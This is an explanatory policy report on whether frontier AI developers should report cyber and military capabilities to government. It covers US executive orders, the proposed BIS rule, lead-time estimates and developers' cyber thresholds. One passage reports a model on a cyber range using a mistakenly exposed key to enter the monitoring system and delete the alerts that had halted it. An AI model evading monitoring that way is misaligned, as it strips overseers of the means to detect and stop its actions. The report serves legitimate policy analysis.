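# Reporting the cyber and military capabilities of frontier AI to government

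## What it means to report an AI capability to government

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release, and some tests measure skills that matter to national security, such as breaking into computer systems. By the spring of 2026, researchers at Anthropic, a US developer, had spent several weeks using an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search widely used software for security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the public announcement of 7 April, reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic briefed senior US officials, including people at CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) and CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre), according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026). An Anthropic official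 told Nextgov/FCW for *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that the briefing came before any external release.

Anthropic had fairly specific findings to report. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to turn flaws it had already found in the Firefox browser into exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. It succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team reran the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way overnight to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit the next morning. Nobody had explicitly trained the model for this. The team attributes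 the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so even Anthropic learned of it by testing.

These are a company's figures about its own product. But the UK government ran its own tests, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports an improvement over earlier models, with the clearest gains in multi-step simulated attacks.

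Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. A model loses this label as newer ones overtake it. The skill in question is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses and can serve defence as well as attack. A bank can search its own software for holes with much the same instructions that a thief would give. Governments have dealt with dual-use goods for a long time, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced models with the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between states on export controls. Reporting that a model has a dual-use skill is therefore not an admission of wrongdoing, since the developer may have built exactly what its customers wanted.

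A reporting trigger is a condition that calls for a report to government. An Anthropic official told Defense One that briefing the government early on Mythos Preview was the company's own priority. Another company with the same test results might have had other priorities. A trigger sets in advance which results or events the government should hear about.

### Compute, capability and incident triggers

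Policymakers have used three triggers for reporting. One is the amount of computation used to train a model, usually called compute. President Biden's October 2023 order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), set its threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer can calculate from its chips and schedule whether a training run will cross a compute threshold before the run begins, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. But compute is only a proxy for the capabilities the government wants to know about. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both exceeded a given threshold, it would not distinguish between them, even though Opus 4.6 produced two exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181.

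A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when the director of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, finds that it passes a classified threshold of cyber capability. This kind of trigger is much closer to the real concern, but the finding then depends on the tests, who runs them, and how hard the testers try.

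The remaining kind is the incident trigger, which an event sets off. Suppose an intruder uses a model to break into a hospital network and copy the patient records, or an AI agent gets into another company's servers during a test. A rule with an incident trigger would require a report of either event, even if the model was small and had never scored well on any test. The drawback is that the report comes only after something has gone wrong.

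A model can easily meet one trigger and not another. A developer that trained an enormous model that is poor at hacking would have to report it only under a compute threshold. A smaller model trained carefully on security work might cross a capability threshold while staying far below 10^26 operations.

### Reports, reviews, licences and publication

A duty to report requires a developer only to give the government information. The developer may continue training the model and may release it the day after reporting, unless another rule forbids it.

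In a government review, officials examine the model itself. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements that give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, access to their major new models before and after public release. Reviewers can find things that the developer missed or preferred to leave out, which someone reading the developer's report mostly cannot. But officials who review a model can't forbid anything unless the law separately gives them that power.

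A licence does carry that power, because the activity is unlawful until the government permits it. The United States came close to licensing one narrow activity with a January 2025 export rule, which would have required a licence to send abroad the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would have started from a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Like the reporting requirement, the rule used compute as a proxy for capability, which Jenner & Block noted in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and according to the law firm Steptoe the Commerce Department would not enforce it in the meantime. The reporting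 requirement and the export rule are easy to confuse because both used the 10^26 threshold, but the reporting requirement obliged companies only to tell the government about their models, not to get its permission.

A duty to publish has a different audience from a duty to report to government. Carlini and colleagues withheld details of the flaws when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview because the makers of the affected software had yet to repair more than 99% of them. They instead published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of documents that will later prove the documents existed. A duty to publish everything would have given attackers those details, whereas a confidential report to government could in principle have included more than the public announcement did. Anthropic was also telling software makers about flaws in their products, but this ordinary practice differs from capability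 reporting because each notice concerns one flaw rather than the model that can find thousands.

Officials have themselves described reporting as if it were an approval process. When reporting under Biden's order began in January 2024, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The mandate gave the Commerce Department test results but set no bar for companies to meet, and as Boak noted, companies did not yet have to follow any common standard in producing the results.

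### Executive Order 14110

The idea of reporting AI capabilities to government entered US policy with the executive order Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order's central term was "dual-use foundation model". This meant a model that was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and could be applied in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

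The Federal Register text gives three examples of such risk. Two are helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control by deception. The third, on cyber, is making powerful attacks possible through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" that works on many different targets. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would fit this wording badly, as would one that could attack only a single obscure program. By this standard, Opus 4.6 looks like a doubtful case on the Firefox results, and Mythos Preview looks like a clear one.

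Two further phrases broadened the definition. A model counted if someone could "easily" modify it to show the dangerous skill, so a developer could not avoid the definition by leaving the last bit of training undone. A model also counted if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the skill, since the model itself still had it.

Companies that were developing such models, or showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed about several matters:

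- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, which is testing by people who take the attacker's part, and the measures taken in response

NIST was to write guidance for the red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on a short list of dangers, which included the discovery of software flaws and development of exploits, biological weapons, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

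In practice, compute rather than capability triggered reporting. The order left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions under which a model became reportable, and it applied compute thresholds until the Secretary did so. The interim threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report once a cluster's theoretical maximum reached 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. A real training run would take longer because clusters never sustain their theoretical maximum.

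The order therefore defined the models it covered by their capabilities but used compute to identify them. Under the interim conditions, a company whose model fell just below the compute threshold would have had nothing to report, even if it had worrying results from hacking tests.

A separate provision on cyber risk from abroad required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The interim test for such potential was again whether training used 10^26 operations on a cluster of the reportable size, so nobody had to examine what the model could do.

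Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report. The act lets the president prepare US industry to supply the national defence, and demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can provide. Because of this legal basis, the reports were meant to help the government obtain AI for national defence as well as guard against its dangers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had to collect them, argued in the Federal Register (2024) that manufacturers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the government had to be ready to ensure they could get the best models. BIS said the government also needed to know whether the models were reliable and well guarded, and what hostile states or groups might do with them.

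### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

BIS began with a one-off mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. That autumn, the Department of Commerce stated that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The Act forbids the government to disclose such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much officials learned about cyber capability.

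In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to make the survey an ongoing reporting requirement. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible, said in the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that BIS was building a system "to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". The requirement would still have been triggered by compute. Anyone in the United States, any US citizen or permanent resident, and any organisation under US law would have had to notify BIS of a training run above 10^26 operations, or of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, whether under way or planned for the next six months. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum network speed between machines from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. It planned a separate survey for biological models.

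On paper that is a huge group of people, but BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies actually exceeded the thresholds. It acknowledged that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. That is very little for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

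Companies would first email BIS a short notice every quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer, 14 to correct an incomplete submission and seven to clarify anything still unclear. A company whose activities had ended would keep confirming this for seven quarters. The questions had to cover the topics in Biden's order and any other matters of safety, reliability or national security risk. But they "may not be limited to" those topics, and LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that BIS would gain extremely broad powers to gather information.

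The weak point was probably speed rather than breadth. If a developer discovered on 16 April that its new model could break into most web browsers, its next notice would be due on 15 July. BIS would then send its questions, and the answers could take another 30 days, so the news might not arrive until the middle of August unless BIS asked earlier or the company called. Quarterly reporting suits the industry studies that the Defense Production Act provides for, but it is poorly suited to sudden discoveries.

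The proposal also left the government dependent on what each company chose to test and write down. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, IAPS asked BIS to let individual employees and third parties report voluntarily as well. This would have given officials some way to notice an omission.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The policy database AGORA, using a copy from mid-November, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). By then, Biden's party had lost the presidential election. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked Biden's order along with several others through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He confirmed the revocation to Congress that March in the White House's *House Document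 119-28* (2025). The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, which was a matter for Congress, but it removed the instruction to use the Act to require this reporting, and so removed the basis for the proposed rule.

The subject came up again on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 and asked developers to come forward voluntarily. Defense One (2026) reported that his administration had changed its approach to AI after Mythos appeared.

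## Why developers would be asked to tell the government

The argument for reporting is much the same whether the government requires reports, as it did under Biden, or asks for them, as it did under Trump. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues set out the original version in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). The ten authors worked at universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind, which would itself have to report. They thought reports would alert people to new risks, push careless developers towards better practice, and show policymakers enough of the technology to regulate it sensibly. National security was only part of their case. They suggested that if a developer reported a new cyber capability, government experts could propose further tests or new safeguards.

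In June 2024, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee argued more narrowly, in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats*, that the people who defend computer networks or guard against biological weapons should hear of a dangerous capability as long as possible before the public does.

The case for reporting rests on four claims. Developers learn of a new capability before anyone else. A government can use that information in ways a developer cannot. Other developers, including some who let anyone download their models, will soon catch up, so the government needs to start early. Developers left to themselves will share too little. The first three claims are reason enough to ask developers to report, and the fourth matters only if reporting is compulsory.

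### Developers usually know first

Companies tend to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Outsiders mostly can't test a model during this period.

Six weeks is how long people at Anthropic could use the model, however, not how long they knew what it could do. They learned that only by testing, so a developer that tests later will also find out later. Kraprayoon and colleagues point out that a capability can even go unnoticed throughout development and be found only after release, when an independent researcher may well be the first to find it.

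Government testers make discoveries too. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. OpenAI may not have known how its models would do on a network that AISI had built. But AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, and the developer normally has to supply that version of a closed model, so officials can make this kind of discovery only after the developer gives them access.

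### What a government can do with the news

A developer knows what its model did to a piece of software in a test, but it probably doesn't know whether a foreign intelligence service has been collecting flaws in that software or which power companies use it. A government may know both. Secrecy limits who else can combine this information with the test results. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants compulsory government reviews, argued in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews.

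A government can also order defensive measures. In the June 2026 order, the White House told CISA to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. It also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and for help getting defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. None of this depends on a developer's report, but a report could change what CISA orders first.

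The British response to AISI's December test is a useful example because the government publicised it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, advised organisations to take systems off the internet where possible and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The advice wasn't new, as he acknowledged, but it had become more urgent. He also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). So a competent security team may learn little from such a warning, although it may help the team get money and attention.

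Developers can do some of this work without the government. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large firms in April 2026, and a later study compared 13 of them with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. According to a social-media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws. That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic chose the participants and the gain falls to about 40% in a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Still, a developer can evidently help Apple or Microsoft by contacting them directly. A government can add most by helping organizations such as rural hospitals, which a developer is much less likely to contact.

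All this assumes a government capable of handling the reports. According to Kolt and colleagues, the recipient of a report must keep the information secure, understand it, have the resources and authority to act on it, and act impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments would have to develop.

### How much time early notice buys

The value of early notice depends on how soon a new model's capability spreads to people the developer can't control. If nobody else could match the model for ten years, the government would have plenty of time to respond even if it first learned about the model from the news. Open-weight models are the clearest route for a capability to spread, because anyone can download the trained parameters, remove the safeguards and run the model in private.

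AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate comes from comparing two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released a little under seven months before it.

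Adding six weeks, or about 1.4 months, makes a seven-month window 20% longer and a four-month window 35% longer. The table repeats the calculation for two other estimates of the lag. One is from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Barry used an index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The last column uses 30 days instead of six weeks, because Trump's framework would give officials up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it.

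| Estimate | Open-weight lag | Gain from six weeks' notice | Gain from 30 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | 14 to 23% | 10 to 16% |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 20 to 35% | 14 to 25% |
| Barry | 6 to 7 months | 20 to 23% | 14 to 16% |

These percentages are based on the generous assumptions that the developer understands and reports the capability on the first day of internal use, that officials start work at once, and that they would otherwise have heard nothing until the announcement. If the developer needs three weeks to understand the capability, the gain in the July 2026 row falls to between 10 and 17%. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview before any external release, so a reporting duty would have given them less than six weeks of extra time, and perhaps very little.

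The lag is also measured from one public release to another. A Chinese developer presumably uses its own models internally before publishing them, just as Anthropic does. Criminals have to wait for the release to download the weights, but the Chinese government might get access earlier.

The lag also varies. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview, which in April became the first model to complete the 32-step attack. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had promised to publish the weights later that month. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview was announced. But it was far less reliable than the strongest US models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws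 in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws on average. Whether the lag was three months or much longer depends on whether an attacker needs to succeed once or most of the time.

A later test suggests a smaller gap. Vals, an AI evaluation company, had models attack two simulated corporate networks. According to Mediafax, which relayed a report in WIRED, an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73% of the goals, and an OpenAI model available only to approved customers met 81%. In the harder scenario, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model met 27.

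A few weeks matter more when AI capabilities are growing quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated internally, and later disclosed, that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows by about 23% in six weeks. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June, intelligence and security leaders from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months.

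Defenders also need enough people to use the extra time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in the autumn of 2026 that strained emergency responders. Lambert thought the strain looked like the system working. Even so, an extra six weeks' warning helps a team less if it is already months behind with its patches.

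### Whether developers would tell anyway

Kolt and colleagues give four reasons why a developer might keep quiet. A report could reveal trade secrets to competitors, damage the company's reputation, or provide evidence for a lawsuit. A developer that reports also takes a business risk that its rivals avoid by saying nothing, so each may wait for the others to go first. Kraprayoon and colleagues expected that without clear channels, the usual result would be silence or premature publication.

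A serious objection is that voluntary sharing seems to be working. In the best-documented case, Anthropic told officials about Mythos Preview though it had no duty to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI both give the government access to major new models, and Trump's framework offers developers a regular way to do the same.

But Mythos Preview was an easy test of voluntary reporting, because Anthropic was about to announce the model publicly and gave up little by telling officials slightly earlier. A harder test would be a company that gets an alarming result a week before a launch, or one that intends to keep its best model for internal use. We would probably not hear about it if such a company failed to report, so the lack of known failures doesn't prove much. The claim that developers will share too little is therefore based on their incentives rather than on a record of concealment, and it has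 the least evidence of the four claims.

Reforms short of a legal duty could improve those incentives. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers who contribute information should receive safety information from others. They also suggest that companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back as they report in good faith. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest contracts in which agencies promise confidentiality and agree not to use what they learn in antitrust cases.

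### Developers beyond the reach of a duty

A US law would not oblige a Chinese developer to report anything to the US government. On this view, honest American companies would file reports while the models that most worry officials would go unreported.

The objection has less force while American companies lead. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but behind the US frontier. If the leaders report, officials learn what the followers will probably be able to do some months later. Because the followers owe no report, officials have more reason to want one from the leaders. Open-weight developers in the United States could fall under the same duty as other developers, and they have a particular reason to report before release, since they can't recall the weights afterwards.

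Governments can also test foreign models themselves, but only once a developer offers them to the public. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, before its weights were due to be released. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. If a foreign laboratory took the lead and kept its model private, reports from American developers would not help, and intelligence agencies would have to assess it.

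### The burden on companies and agencies

Reporting takes up companies' staff time, and an agency can receive more reports than it can process. Kraprayoon and colleagues address the first problem by limiting the duty to a few large companies. They expected 5 to 10 developers to submit most of the early reports, and 100 to 1,000 reports a year in total. To handle them, they proposed an office of 15 people with a budget of $8 million. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is little if even one report prevents a serious attack.

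The range is less reassuring if the reports are meant to give early warning. With 1,000 reports a year from five companies, each company would send almost four a week, and officials could easily miss the important one. With 100 reports a year from ten companies, each would send fewer than one a month. The difference depends mostly on how clearly the rule defines what to report.

In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that doesn't know which incidents it must report may report everything to be safe, or nothing until its lawyers agree. Reporting on AI capabilities could easily have the same problem, especially as Axios found confusion across the industry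 over how to measure AI risk.

A government could avoid some of the work by asking developers only about incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that many existing frameworks already cover these. Kraprayoon and colleagues value incident reports but also want capability reports, so that defenders can prevent some of the incidents.

### Free speech

In the United States, a company could object that a duty to report forces it to speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. Courts are already considering a related question, because Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Lawfare, a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, and the dispute is now on appeal. The refusal does not settle whether the law is constitutional,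 and LawAI warns that laws of this type can face First Amendment scrutiny.

The Supreme Court has used different standards for different kinds of compelled disclosure, but under all of them the government must prove that a requirement "is appropriately tailored to a sufficiently important goal", according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024). *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects most AI output, but that some disclosure requirements may still be constitutional, as they appear to be for corporate and commercial speech. It cites *Citizens United*, the 2010 case on corporate political spending, in which eight of the nine justices accepted disclosure rules.

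A narrow requirement to report cyber capability should do fairly well by this standard, because protecting the country from attack is an important goal and a few companies would give the government factual test results in confidence. A duty to answer whatever officials chose to ask, like the one in the rule BIS proposed in 2024, would be harder to defend as tailored. A ban on publishing research, which a reporting requirement does not impose, would be harder still to defend, because courts presume that prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional.

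Even people with an interest in a strong free-speech defence don't seem to expect much of it against reporting requirements. A speaker on *AI and the First Amendment*, a podcast from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, thought factual warnings and disclosures would be the hardest rules to challenge, provided companies did not have to voice claims they disagreed with. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries instead that the combined pressure of one bill's required disclosures, "voluntary" standards and outside audits would lead developers to narrow the lawful speech their models produce. Cyber reporting could have this effect if companies made their models refuse ordinary security questions to stay below a threshold.

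### Whether a duty would discourage testing

A company that never tests its model for hacking skill has no results to report. Kolt and colleagues warned of this problem in their own proposal, saying that a legal duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. They did not measure the size of this effect. Biden's order had the same weakness at first, because it required companies to report only the red-team results they already had.

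Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from legal liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. They would combine it with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and with approved auditors who could help detect it. A safe harbour would address the fear of lawsuits, but a company might still worry that a bad result would delay its launch or reach the press.

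A more direct solution would be to require a minimum set of tests or to let officials do the testing. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler chose the second option in their American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, so the bill goes well beyond a duty to report.

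The risk that a reporting duty would discourage testing is probably modest for cyber capabilities, because companies have their own reasons to test them. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer selected customers models that are good at finding security flaws, and they need to know how good those models are. They have less commercial reason to look for behaviour that no customer wants, such as an agent attacking computers outside its test, so a reporting duty would be more likely to discourage those tests.

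### The weaker case for military capabilities

Much of this argument changes for military capabilities such as planning operations or picking targets from drone footage. The developer may not be the first to know about such a capability, or may not recognise what its own test results mean. Skill at analysing images has military value only in combination with particular sensors, weapons and tactics, and an armed force that has adapted the model to its own secret data may understand that value long before the company does.

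Government expertise matters more for military capabilities, since officials can judge the military significance of a result far better than most developers. But officials can do less with an early warning. When a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can write a patch and CISA can tell agencies to install it. No comparable fix exists when a model helps an opposing army plan faster. Officials could tighten export controls or change their own defences, but both usually take longer than six weeks.

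The lead time for military uses is also unknown. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so the 4 to 7 months may not apply. A company that hopes to sell to the armed forces has a strong reason to tell them how good its model is, but less reason to tell them that a foreign army could use it too.

Trump's order reflects this difference, at least in effect, because its threshold covers only cyber capability. The review in the Gottheimer and Lawler bill would also cover AI help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons but, as MeriTalk describes it, not conventional military uses.

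## Choosing the cyber capabilities that count

The cyber threshold in Trump's order is classified, so outsiders can't tell which hacking skills would make a model a covered frontier model. Developers' own published definitions are the best public guide to where a government might draw the line. Many refer to particular parts of an attack, and a model can be very good at one part and poor at another.

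### What a model adds at each stage

To break into an organisation and do harm, an attacker usually has to learn about the target, find a flaw in its software, build an exploit, move from the first machine to more valuable ones, avoid notice, and steal or destroy something. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain. Attackers skip steps when they can. For example, someone who has bought a stolen password may not need an exploit.

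The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) draws on discussions among experts from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about how to set thresholds for cyber capability. It recommends identifying the steps where attackers tend to get stuck, since help matters most there. A model can add skill (the attacker can do something new), speed, scale (more targets at once) or autonomy (nobody has to guide the work).

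Reconnaissance means gathering information about the target, such as which software it runs and who works there. Much of this is public, and a patient person can collect it without special training. A model mostly adds speed and scale, because it can quickly read what a thousand companies have published. Attackers also use what they learn to trick employees into giving up passwords. Models add some skill to this, since they let a criminal who writes poor English write a convincing message. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, AI has made phishing and deepfakes far more effective.

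Finding a flaw takes more expertise, especially if it is a zero-day, a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it. A model can enable a novice to find flaws, and it lets an expert search for them on a larger scale. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's statement that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity.

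An attacker who has found a flaw must still turn it into a working attack. Modern browsers, for example, run web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer, so an attacker often has to combine several flaws. Few people can do this, so a model's help probably matters most at this stage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which GPT-6 Astra built a complete attack of this kind, which escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. Models can also help produce exploits in large numbers. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were new.

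The first machine an intruder reaches is often of little value, such as a receptionist's laptop. The intruder then has to collect passwords, gain more access rights and work towards more valuable machines, deciding at each step what to try next. A model adds autonomy by making these decisions itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example from a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. The model found that an internal server was running a modified program, obtained a copy, analysed how it worked, and used a flaw in the program to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when people gave them the exact memory addresses they needed.

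The same model was worse at staying hidden. In another scenario it set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had exposed the key by mistake, and once the company fixed this, the model failed. A model that is good at staying hidden gives an attacker skill, and perhaps speed, because a fast attack may be over before anyone reads the alerts. Consistency also helps, since every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

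Causing the damage is often the part of an attack that takes the least skill. Code that copies or encrypts files is not hard to write, and a model mainly lets a criminal produce it faster. Industrial equipment is different, because someone who wants to stop a water pump or open a circuit breaker has to understand how it works. A model that supplied this knowledge would give attackers a skill that few of them have.

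Autonomy is most valuable to an attacker when it covers every stage of an attack. The number of organisations a human team can attack is limited by how many people it has to run the attacks. CSIS expects skilled attackers to direct groups of AI agents against targets around the world at once, and cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 as an early example.

### National security and ordinary crime

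Most cybercrime does not threaten national security. OpenAI separates ordinary cybercrime from national security threats mainly by how the attackers work. It applies the term "frontier-level cyber operations" to "sustained, campaign-driven activities" that combine several capabilities over time, for purposes such as espionage, coercion or large-scale disruption. It treats phishing, password theft, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse.

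This helps to explain why some kinds of AI assistance worry governments more than others. A criminal who wants a quick payment can give up on a difficult target and try an easier one. A foreign intelligence service that wants to stay inside a particular electricity company's network for a year can't switch targets, so it has to find its own way in, move around and remain hidden. A model that adds skill or autonomy at those stages changes what the service can do much more than one that makes scam emails cheaper to write.

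OpenAI's distinction is less useful for predicting harm. Ransomware that a gang sends out at random can still shut down a hospital, and many small crimes can add up to a large loss. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to compare help that makes thousands of novices slightly more dangerous with help that lets one group carry out an enormous attack.

A government could also separate crime from national security by setting a minimum amount of harm, but OpenAI uses two very different minimums. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains its High and Critical levels, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers any single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion.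 A government would probably want the lower figures for reporting, since an attack that killed 60 people would be a national emergency in most countries.

### How developers define the threshold

The table compares the main published thresholds. The wording for Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft comes from the Forum, which collected it in January 2026.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Attacker | Target |
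|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Not specified | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Little or no human guidance | "Many hardened real-world critical systems", for the exploits |
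| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add harm at severe scale | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amazon | Help find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | "Moderately skilled" | Not specified |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a whole corporate network automatically | None needed | Fully patched, with good login security |
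| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | None needed | Popular, well-secured software |
| Microsoft, High | Give meaningful help with "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure |

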